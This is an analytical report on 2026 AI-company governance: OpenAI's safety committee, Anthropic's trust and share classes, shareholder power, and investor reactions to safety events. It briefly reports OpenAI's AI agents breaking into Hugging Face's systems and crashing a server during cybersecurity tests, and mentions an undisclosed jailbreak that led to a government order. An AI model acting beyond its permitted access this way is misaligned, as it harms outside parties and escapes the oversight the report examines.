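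Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of advocates who had opposed the original plan. Other shareholders may have some way to remove a director, but the Foundation would choose the replacement. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or, with narrow exceptions, to create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors.

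If a government body published an official risk finding against an OpenAI model, the committee could stop the release without consulting investors, but whether it would is less certain. OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", and a director who considers only the mission may still conclude that releasing the model soon would benefit humanity. OpenAI also removed "safely" from its mission statement during the reorganisation (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). This probably matters less than the lack of a definition of "safety and security", because the attorneys general wrote safety into the terms separately.

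Critics' main complaint was that the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the original plan, welcomed the committee's powers but told Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the overlap undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Every Foundation director except Kolter also joined the company's board, so to use that power against the board they would have had to dismiss themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that these directors largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

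### How the committee has used its powers

In May 2026, Kolter testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. On many other occasions, he said, its requests for more information before a final review had caused delays. He said nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, found this encouraging but noted that neither the dates nor the reasons are public.

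The testimony weakens Weissman's objection. OpenAI has delayed models at the request of people investors did not choose, and no investor is known to have protested. But nobody outside the company can tell how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. A committee meets less resistance when it asks for an extra week of tests than when it holds back a finished product for three months while a competitor releases its own.

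July's break-in at Hugging Face is evidence to the contrary. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of their tests on 27 June and advised that they did not need to stop it. After the AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. All this happened before any release, and at that stage the power to halt releases is of little use unless the committee also learns what is happening inside the company.

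The group's audit suggests that the committee is poorly equipped to find out. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide when a model is safe to release. The framework dated from April 2025, so it mentioned neither the new structure nor the committee's power to halt a release. The group campaigns for stricter control of OpenAI and tends to read gaps in the public record as warning signs, but it marked many of the commitments as met or probably met.

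OpenAI's boards changed twice in the summer of 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both boards in July. Vélez and Vince run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which gives them some interest in getting new models promptly.

In September Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. Given these views, he is probably less likely than almost any other director to dismiss an official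 finding.

Christiano's appointment may also have met a late October 2026 deadline for the Foundation to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board. His statement mentions only the nonprofit, so he appears to satisfy Delaware's version of the requirement. California's version requires a "current" director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025.

The courts have not changed OpenAI's structure so far. Musk, who co-founded the company, had sued for $150 billion over its move away from its nonprofit origins, but a jury rejected his case on 18 May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In November Bonta, the California Attorney General, sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites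 the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum of 2025. By naming the Foundation as a defendant, he treats the body meant to supervise the company as partly responsible for what happened.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns, the stated public benefit and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. The current Delaware statute, *Public Benefit Corporations*, does not specify how much weight to give each. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

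The law also strongly protects directors' decisions about the balance. A court will treat a decision as proper if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict.

A director who gets the balance wrong is also unlikely to have to pay damages. Delaware law lets a company's charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. The law does not treat a failure to balance as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

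Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Before Anthropic listed in November, shareholders needed 2% of the company to sue its directors, a stake worth about $19 billion at the $965 billion valuation of its last private round. Since the listing, they have needed only $2 million in shares. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of it is worth $25 billion at the latest valuation. Microsoft and SoftBank each own enough of OpenAI to sue alone, but Amazon's first $15 billion bought slightly less than 2%, so it might need to join with another shareholder. The law also counts non-voting shares, so Amazon and Google could sue Anthropic's directors even though they have no general vote.

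Public benefit law requires directors to consider the people a model might harm, but nobody outside the company can enforce that duty in court. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital could still sue for its losses under ordinary law, but it could not ask a judge to rule that the board should have waited to release the model.

### Could shareholders punish a delay, or force one?

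Suppose a government testing body publicly warns about a Claude model, Anthropic's board holds the model back for three months, and the share price falls by 5%. At a value of $1.4 trillion, that is a loss of $70 billion. Many shareholders could meet the $2 million threshold and sue, but they would almost certainly lose. They would have to prove that the directors were badly informed, that they had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person would have waited. The public warning would make the last almost impossible to prove.

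A shareholder would have an even weaker case against OpenAI's directors for ignoring her losses, because the company's charter forbids them to consider such losses when they make decisions about safety.

Courts also give considerable deference to directors of ordinary companies such as Alphabet. But the Meta case confirmed that these directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, so they would need to argue that a delay served the company in the long run by avoiding lawsuits or protecting its reputation. A board can usually make that argument. The public benefit form matters most when the argument is false, because it allows directors to openly choose a delay that will leave shareholders poorer.

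If the board instead releases the model despite the finding, a pension fund that wanted a delay could sue. The fund would face the same test, which would now protect the decision to release. A judge would be very unlikely to overrule the directors if they had read the finding, questioned their engineers and recorded their reasons, such as that customers needed the model to repair their own software.

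Anthropic's board could present speed as part of its public benefit. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were the company's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic can only lead on safety if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who sincerely believed this could release a dangerous model early and still claim to have balanced the three interests as the law requires.

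The fund would have a chance if the directors had never looked at the finding, or if one of them stood to gain personally from the release. But a normal lawsuit takes much longer than three months. To stop the release, the fund would need an emergency order, which would require persuading a judge within days that it was likely to win.

OpenAI's directors have less freedom here. If their own records showed that they had released a model to protect revenue, they would have broken the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The memorandum lets California's attorney general enforce that rule in San Francisco Superior Court. Shareholders are not parties to the memorandum, though they might try to rely on the company's charter. Even if they succeeded, the court would probably tell the directors to decide again for the right reasons, and the directors could again choose to release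 the model.

Shareholders can therefore do little in court to punish a company for being cautious, and even less to force it to be cautious. A lawsuit might still embarrass a board by making its records public. But the people with the power to demand a delay at OpenAI are Kolter's committee and the two attorneys general, and none of them answers to investors.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

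In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), two Harvard legal scholars argue that this independence can backfire as a safety measure. They studied companies that raise money from profit-seeking investors but let "guardians", people those investors did not choose, decide how much profit to give up for a mission. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, they found only one example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

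When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board that could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. The independent directors chose their own successors, and Unilever kept control of operations and finance. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Customers boycotted Unilever in response, and several American states sold its securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so the board's decision hurt investors and led to the sales that the directors had wanted to prevent.

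Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, after which Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Critics usually argue that guardians will do too little because they give way to founders, to employees paid in shares and to the company's need for money. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but add that guardians may also do too much, because no one can dismiss them or design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity.

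Fried told Fortune that OpenAI's current directors are hardly more constrained than those of 2023 (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He did not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but thought a structure has to work for successors who may be less agreeable. He preferred Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of shareholders can remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power. Because the trustees know this, he expected them to back down if investors strongly objected.

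Fried likes the arrangement because trustees who back down when investors object will not harm the investors much. But those trustees may also back down when investors want a dangerous model released, so a safety finding may not delay the release. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and does not claim to know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors can remove.

Its evidence is necessarily thin because it covers only three companies. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the announcement, but some of the decline had other causes, including investors' negative reaction in January 2022 to Unilever's bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business.

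Neither failure involved a decision to hold back a dangerous product. Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on a foreign conflict, and OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive without explaining why. The closest precedent for delaying a model is the one Kolter described in evidence he gave the same month the paper came out. Two formal requests and several informal ones led to no boycott or staff revolt. Such quiet successes are easy to miss in a study that begins with public disasters.

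Unilever could undo its guardians' decision because it controlled the business, but OpenAI's investors cannot release a model that the safety committee has stopped. The paper's point about competitors is harder to answer, because a rival without guardians can release a similar model and take the customers. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians at one or two companies will do society little good unless the rest of the industry adopts them, and they expect few companies to do so voluntarily.

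The same legal freedom protects a board whether it delays a release after an official finding or goes ahead. On balance, this freedom helps safety if most investors prefer speed, as the value they place on growth suggests. But it also makes the choice of directors more important than the wording of the law. A committee that includes Christiano would probably interpret a finding very differently from one made up of OpenAI's customers.

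Investors may still be able to weaken the structure. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's governance prevents it from listing at a reasonable valuation, it might ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 terms. Investors could start that negotiation just by offering a lower price for the shares, without a vote or a lawsuit. Bonta or his successor could refuse, because California's memorandum can end only with the consent of both sides.

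## What shareholders of listed developers can vote on

Shareholders of the four listed developers vote at least once a year on directors and shareholder proposals. But at each company, founders hold enough votes to decide almost any ballot on their own.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes, which separate the right to profit from the right to vote.

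| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and earlier investors | Yes | One per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
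| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | A few limited matters |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that Anthropic can sell any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the Class F vote.

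The purpose of the Class E shares is less clear. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described them as tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, while Popular AI read the filing as giving employees a vote on certain protections. Nothing suggests that the shares give holders a vote on releasing a model.

The public has much less than 49.9% of the vote, because insiders and earlier investors own most of the Class A shares. Each founder has about 240 million of them, according to Lichtenberg. If the seven founders' 1.68 billion shares are 12.6% of the company, it has about 13.3 billion shares. Amazon and Google hold 28% of these without a vote. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds another 6.5%, also without a vote, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). That leaves a little under 9 billion voting shares, of which the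 public bought 1.127 billion at the listing.

On this rough count, investors who bought at the listing have about 6.5% of the general vote. The founders have close to 60%, because their Class A shares add nearly ten percentage points to the 50.1%.

### If every public shareholder wanted a delay

Suppose a testing body publishes an official risk finding against a new Claude model, and every outside holder of Class A shares wants Anthropic to wait three months before releasing it. They could not vote on the delay, because the company's managers decide on product releases. At the next annual meeting they could vote against the three directors whom Class A and Class F elect together, but they would lose. According to the prospectus, they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

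They could also propose that the board adopt a policy of waiting after official findings. Federal rules require a shareholder submitting a proposal to have owned at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day of trading cannot meet the one-year requirement until November 2027, so their proposal would probably not reach a vote before 2028. Such proposals are usually advisory, and the founders could defeat this one anyway.

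The founders' control has one gap. They decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, and without a majority, those votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If 70% of Class A votes supported a proposal to wait, 70% of Class F votes would then support it too, and it would pass. But if all seven founders vote yes or no, one side always has a majority, so a deadlock would require someone to abstain or leave.

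Outside shareholders who thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust's trustees were ignoring the finding might try to make the trust act. The trust agreement lets some of them enforce its terms in court. According to Sharma (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year, and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares the trustees own.

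Ten percent of the voting shares would be roughly 870 million shares, worth about $72 billion at the listing price of $83 and equal to more than three-quarters of the shares sold at the listing. A few of the largest fund managers might reach the threshold together, but they would have to hold their shares for a year first, and the release would be over long before then. The founders' company, Anthropic itself and the trustees can enforce the agreement without meeting either requirement.

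A shareholder with $2 million of stock could instead sue the directors under public benefit law, but would be very unlikely to win. Otherwise, unhappy shareholders can sell their stock or try to persuade the people who do have power.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted someone other than shareholders to choose directors. Customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over the harm it might do them, but the general public cannot. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so the board has good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021 and gave the trustees a special share in 2023. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later.

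The company chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have appointed their own successors, who serve one-year terms. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, remains from the original group. Paul Christiano, another of the original trustees, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Lichtenberg lists three other trustees in October 2026: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security and joined that month. The fifth seat was empty.

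Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. He expects it to run the company once enough founders have left (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The first trustees included an AI safety specialist, but none of the four trustees in October was one. Still, people with government experience may be readier than most to take a government body's finding seriously.

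The trustees can learn much more than shareholders can. When Morley and colleagues described the arrangement in 2023, the trustees could request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic could refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. If a testing body had privately sent Anthropic a worrying result, the trustees could probably have asked to see it, provided they knew or suspected that it existed. An investor would have had no such right.

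Accounts differ on how much the trust can do with what it learns. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI notes that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is indirect, since they can replace directors who refuse to hold back a dangerous model with directors who would hold it back. Four directors are a majority of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive.

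Investors had slightly more formal influence over Anthropic's board when the company was private. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in early October 2026, lists who had elected each director. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings of Netflix, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat it could fill was vacant.

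In 2023, Anthropic created a board seat for investors so that their views would be represented directly. Until the listing, it was the only seat investors could fill without the founders. Class A and Class F holders now elect that director together, so the founders decide who fills it.

### How the founders could remove the trust

Under the original rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protected shareholders. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised concerns about this power because Anthropic had not published the required majority, and Amazon and Google might have controlled much of the vote.

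The listing changed this balance. NPR reports that dissolving the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Amazon and Google therefore have no say in the decision, and any one co-founder can block outside investors from dissolving the trust.

This weakens Fried and Reiter's case for Anthropic's structure, because their case relied on investors being able to end the trust. The trustees now mainly have to worry about the founders.

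Roberto Tallarita sees a danger in that. He told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of additional tests, for example, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz reads the filing the same way. If both are right, the founders' 50.1% share does not decide the second vote by itself, since the founders would otherwise not need the employees.

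Founders and employees might have enough votes between them. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, and that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. On the rough share count above, the two groups would own something like half the voting Class A shares. The true figure could be lower because some employees' equity may not carry votes yet, and employees would not all vote the same way. But the founders would need few allies among the outside investors, and some of those investors would probably also want the model released.

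In November 2023, employees who owned shares helped Sam Altman prevail over OpenAI's safety-minded board, although that dispute was not about a model. Anthropic's founders could prevail over a safety-minded board in much the same way. OpenAI's directors had to be pressed to resign, but Anthropic's rules provide for a vote that could remove its trustees' power. The trustees might back down if threatened with that vote.

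It might also fail. All seven founders would have to agree to publicly abolish a body they created to protect the company's mission, and they would be doing so to release a model over the trustees' objections. If an official finding had prompted the dispute, the founders would also be defying a government body. Employees might not support them either, given how many people at the leading developers have asked for a slowdown.

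### Who decides on a release

Neither the shareholders nor the trust normally decides whether Anthropic releases a model. According to Sharma, a specialist team first studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case and may delay the model, restrict who can use it or withhold it from general use. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the process. In October its members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust.

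The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous abilities, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They judge whether the company's Risk Report assesses the dangers adequately and whether its plans to develop or release a model are acceptable.

The board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds relatively little danger beyond the risks that other developers' systems create anyway.

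Suppose a testing body finds that a new Claude model can break into hospital computer systems. If Anthropic argues that two rival models can already do this, it needs approval from both the trustees and the directors to proceed. If it argues that its own safeguards will stop criminals from using the ability, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide without that approval. The trust's direct say therefore depends on which argument the company makes. Executives in a hurry would have some reason to choose the safeguards argument, even if the argument about rivals were stronger.

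The directors could still intervene in the second case, since they supervise the chief executive. But they would have to raise any objection themselves, perhaps only days before the release. Sharma asks how the company would resolve disagreements between its managers, the board and the trust, and who would ensure that everyone had given the required approvals before a release. A finding that identified the weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards would give the directors something specific to ask about.

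### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

None of the other listed groups has anything like the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their founders control the shareholder vote and the choice of directors.

| Company | Who controls the vote | Approximate share of votes | Approximate share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52% | 12% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% | 13% |
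| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk | 79% before it merged with xAI | 42% before it merged with xAI |

Page and Brin each control about a quarter of Alphabet's votes, so they can decide a vote only if they agree. If one of them supported a delay after a finding against a Gemini model, he and the outside shareholders could outvote the other. At Meta and SpaceX, one person can decide the vote. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, similarly contrasts Musk's control of SpaceX with that of Anthropic's seven founders, who have to persuade one another.

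Structures like these have become common. In 2025, 41% of companies listing in the United States had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg. Investors often object to these structures but buy the shares anyway. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with unequal votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points.

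These figures suggest that a founder faces little financial penalty for ignoring shareholders' wish for a vote, so investors have not been able to use the listing price to demand one. The figures don't prove that founder control makes companies perform better, because investors may want shares in the most promising companies badly enough to let their founders keep control.

### What shareholders have asked about AI

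Shareholders of the big technology companies have voted on many proposals about AI. The votes give some idea of how much caution investors want, although the proposals with the most support were only requests for information.

| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour | Independent votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on the risks of AI | About 10% | Slightly higher |
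| Meta, May 2024 | A report on false information from generative AI | About 17% | About 54% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A similar report | About 18% | About 46% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% | About the same |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | A report on whether its human rights checks prevent misuse of its AI and cloud services | About 26% | About the same |

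At Meta, 54% of independent votes (those the company's founders and managers do not control) supported the 2024 proposal, but it received only 17% of all votes. These figures imply that insiders cast about 69% of the votes (1 − 17/54 ≈ 0.69). That is more than Zuckerberg's 61% of the voting power because he votes all his shares, while many small investors do not vote. Even if every independent voter had supported the proposal, it would have received only about 31%.

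In spring 2025, shareholders at Amazon and Meta rejected requests for reports on the data the companies use for AI. Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal about the effects of AI-driven advertising on human rights.

Founder control explains the defeat at Meta but not the defeats at Microsoft and Amazon, where no one holds a majority of the votes. Most shareholders there chose not to support the proposals, perhaps because they thought the companies already published enough or that the requests were badly drafted. Their votes still give reason to doubt that investors would demand a delay, since a report costs a large company almost nothing, whereas holding back a model for three months could cost it billions of dollars.

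The largest fund managers are part of the reason. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard voted on about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies and supported none of them. BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide, and fewer than 2% a year later. Both said that many proposals were too prescriptive or had little to do with a company's long-term value. These votes offer little support for the theory that diversified shareholders will restrain harmful companies.

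Shareholder votes would also be too slow a response to an urgent finding, even if more shareholders supported the proposals. Proposals must usually reach the company about four months before it sends out its voting papers, and companies normally hold one meeting a year. If a testing body published a finding about a Google model in July, Alphabet's shareholders would have to wait until the following June to vote on it.

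### How US rules have made this harder

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, decides when a company must put a shareholder's proposal on the ballot. One long-standing rule lets companies leave out proposals about their "ordinary business", such as which products to sell and when. A company could probably leave out a request to delay a particular model unless the shareholder showed that the request raised a larger question of policy.

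In February 2025, the SEC's staff withdrew guidance from 2021 under which a proposal could qualify because it concerned an issue of broad importance to society. A shareholder now has to show that the issue is significant for the particular company, which is harder. An official finding would help because it would tie a general worry about AI to one company's product.

In November 2025 the SEC announced that, through September 2026, its staff would stop giving opinions on most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. A company could exclude a proposal if it declared that it had a reasonable basis. A shareholder who disagreed could go to court, which costs far more than writing to a regulator. The month before, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to vote on advisory proposals. If courts had ruled that it does not, many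 of the proposals in the table might never have reached a ballot.

State law may restrict shareholders further. Since 2025, Texas has allowed some listed companies to require shareholders to own at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes to make a proposal. SpaceX has been incorporated in Texas since 2024.

The rules also discourage private pressure. An investor that owns more than 5% of a company can report its stake on a short form if it doesn't try to influence control of the company. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that an investor might lose this right if it made its votes for directors depend on whether the company adopted a particular policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the change. A fund manager with a stake that large can still tell Alphabet that it is worried about a safety finding, but it may have to file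 much more detailed reports on its holdings if it threatens to vote against the directors unless they delay the model's release.

### Does founder control make releases safer?

Founders who control the vote can ignore shareholders who want a model released sooner. Anthropic's founders told investors before the listing that they reserve the right to move more slowly for safety, even if competitors gain. Vonk recounts their example, a model they at first withheld from wide release because of its hacking abilities. The filing says Anthropic has also chosen not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to save computing power for research and safety. An activist investor with enough votes might have objected to both decisions. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect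 the leaders from outside shareholders.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Meta, where outside investors asked for years for more attention to children's safety. In 2024, one such proposal won a majority of the independent votes and still failed. According to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting these shareholders. Nobody can know whether the reports the shareholders wanted would have prevented the harm, but in this case the independent shareholders were more cautious than the founder, who was able to ignore them.

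So founder control is safer only where founders are more cautious than their shareholders. That seems likely at Anthropic, judging by what its founders say and how most investors prioritize growth, but it is less obvious elsewhere. Mowshowitz doubts even Anthropic's commitment, because he thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will slow down on a large scale only if the whole industry does.

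The founders also have personal reasons to want a high share price. Each has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, but that leaves a fifth of a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the charities will also receive more if the price rises. A founder who sells too many shares can also lose their place in the group that casts the Class F vote. This rule keeps the founders committed to the company and part of their wealth tied to its success.

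Founder control at Anthropic will also end one day, because the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders or their successors have remained in the group for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, while the trust would keep its majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some of their directors each year. Whether investors wanted to speed up releases or slow them down, the trust's directors could still outvote theirs.

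Until then, much depends on Amodei's pledge at the listing that Anthropic would not give in to business pressure. The share structure makes the pledge easier to keep, because no group of investors can remove him for holding back a model, but it also prevents them from removing him if he breaks the pledge.

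## How investors reacted to warnings and government orders in 2026

Investors who cannot outvote a founder can still sell their shares, refuse to provide new money or complain in public. Different kinds of news gave them several occasions to do so in 2026. Unlike an official risk finding, a government order costs shareholders money whether or not they believe in the danger. A developer's own decision to slow down also costs them money, and investors learn from it that the people who know the model best are worried.

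| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of news |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspends both | Government order |
| Early summer | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in stages after officials object to a full release | Close to a government order |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents broke into another company's systems | Security incident |
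| August | OpenAI pauses part of its work on a new model, Astra | Developer's own decision |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agree | Developers' own warning |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| 18 November | Researchers and public figures call Anthropic unsafe | Private warning |

None of these events was an official risk finding.

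### How to measure a reaction

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with any one company. Economists therefore calculate the *abnormal return*, the part of a share's price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (sensitivity × market return)

The sensitivity, which economists call beta, is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Full studies also allow for the share's average daily rise, but this makes almost no difference over a single day.

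On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's call, Nvidia closed down 3.36% and the S&P 500 index of large American companies closed down 0.48%. Both figures come from a Korean market report, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026). If Nvidia's sensitivity to the market is 1.8, a plausible figure for a large chipmaker, the market's fall accounts for a drop of 0.86% (1.8 × 0.48), which leaves an abnormal return of about −2.5%. The assumed sensitivity matters little here because the market moved so little. A sensitivity of 1 gives an abnormal return of −2.9%, and 2.5 gives −2.2%.

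This calculation slightly understates Nvidia's fall, because Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500. If it makes up 8% of the index, it caused 0.27 points of the 0.48% drop, and the other companies together fell by about 0.23%. Measured against them, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −2.9%.

Nvidia's shares also move on days without important news. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2%, a fall of 2.5% or more will happen by chance on about one day in ten. A one-day fall in a single company's shares is therefore weak evidence that investors reacted to a warning. A pattern across many companies is better evidence, especially if some of their shares rise.

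The method also needs a share price, which the most important companies lacked for most of 2026. Before Anthropic listed in November, no Western company that earned nearly all its revenue from AI models had listed shares. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a poor substitute. On 17 July its shares fell 3.6% to their lowest level since it had listed, according to OPB's *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). AI shares were swinging widely at the time, and SpaceX had just aborted a test flight of its Starship rocket, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the fall.

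### The June order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within hours, according to the online essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. The suspension lasted several weeks, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

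Officials acted after hearing of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The White House called the jailbreak very serious but kept the details secret. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who set up Microsoft's first programme to reward people for finding bugs, reviewed the public account and thought the model was working as intended. So investors could see what the order cost Anthropic but had little basis for judging the danger that prompted it.

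Anthropic was private in June, so it had no public share price for the order to move. Shares in Alphabet and Amazon, its biggest outside shareholders, both fell on 22 June while the models were still unavailable, but Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about the cost of AI. Even if the order had hurt Amazon, the effect would have been hard to see in its share price. If the order had cut Anthropic's $965 billion valuation by 10% and Amazon owned 15% of the company, Amazon would have lost about $14 billion. That is about 0.6% of Amazon's value if it was worth around $2.5 trillion, and its shares often move more than that on an ordinary day.

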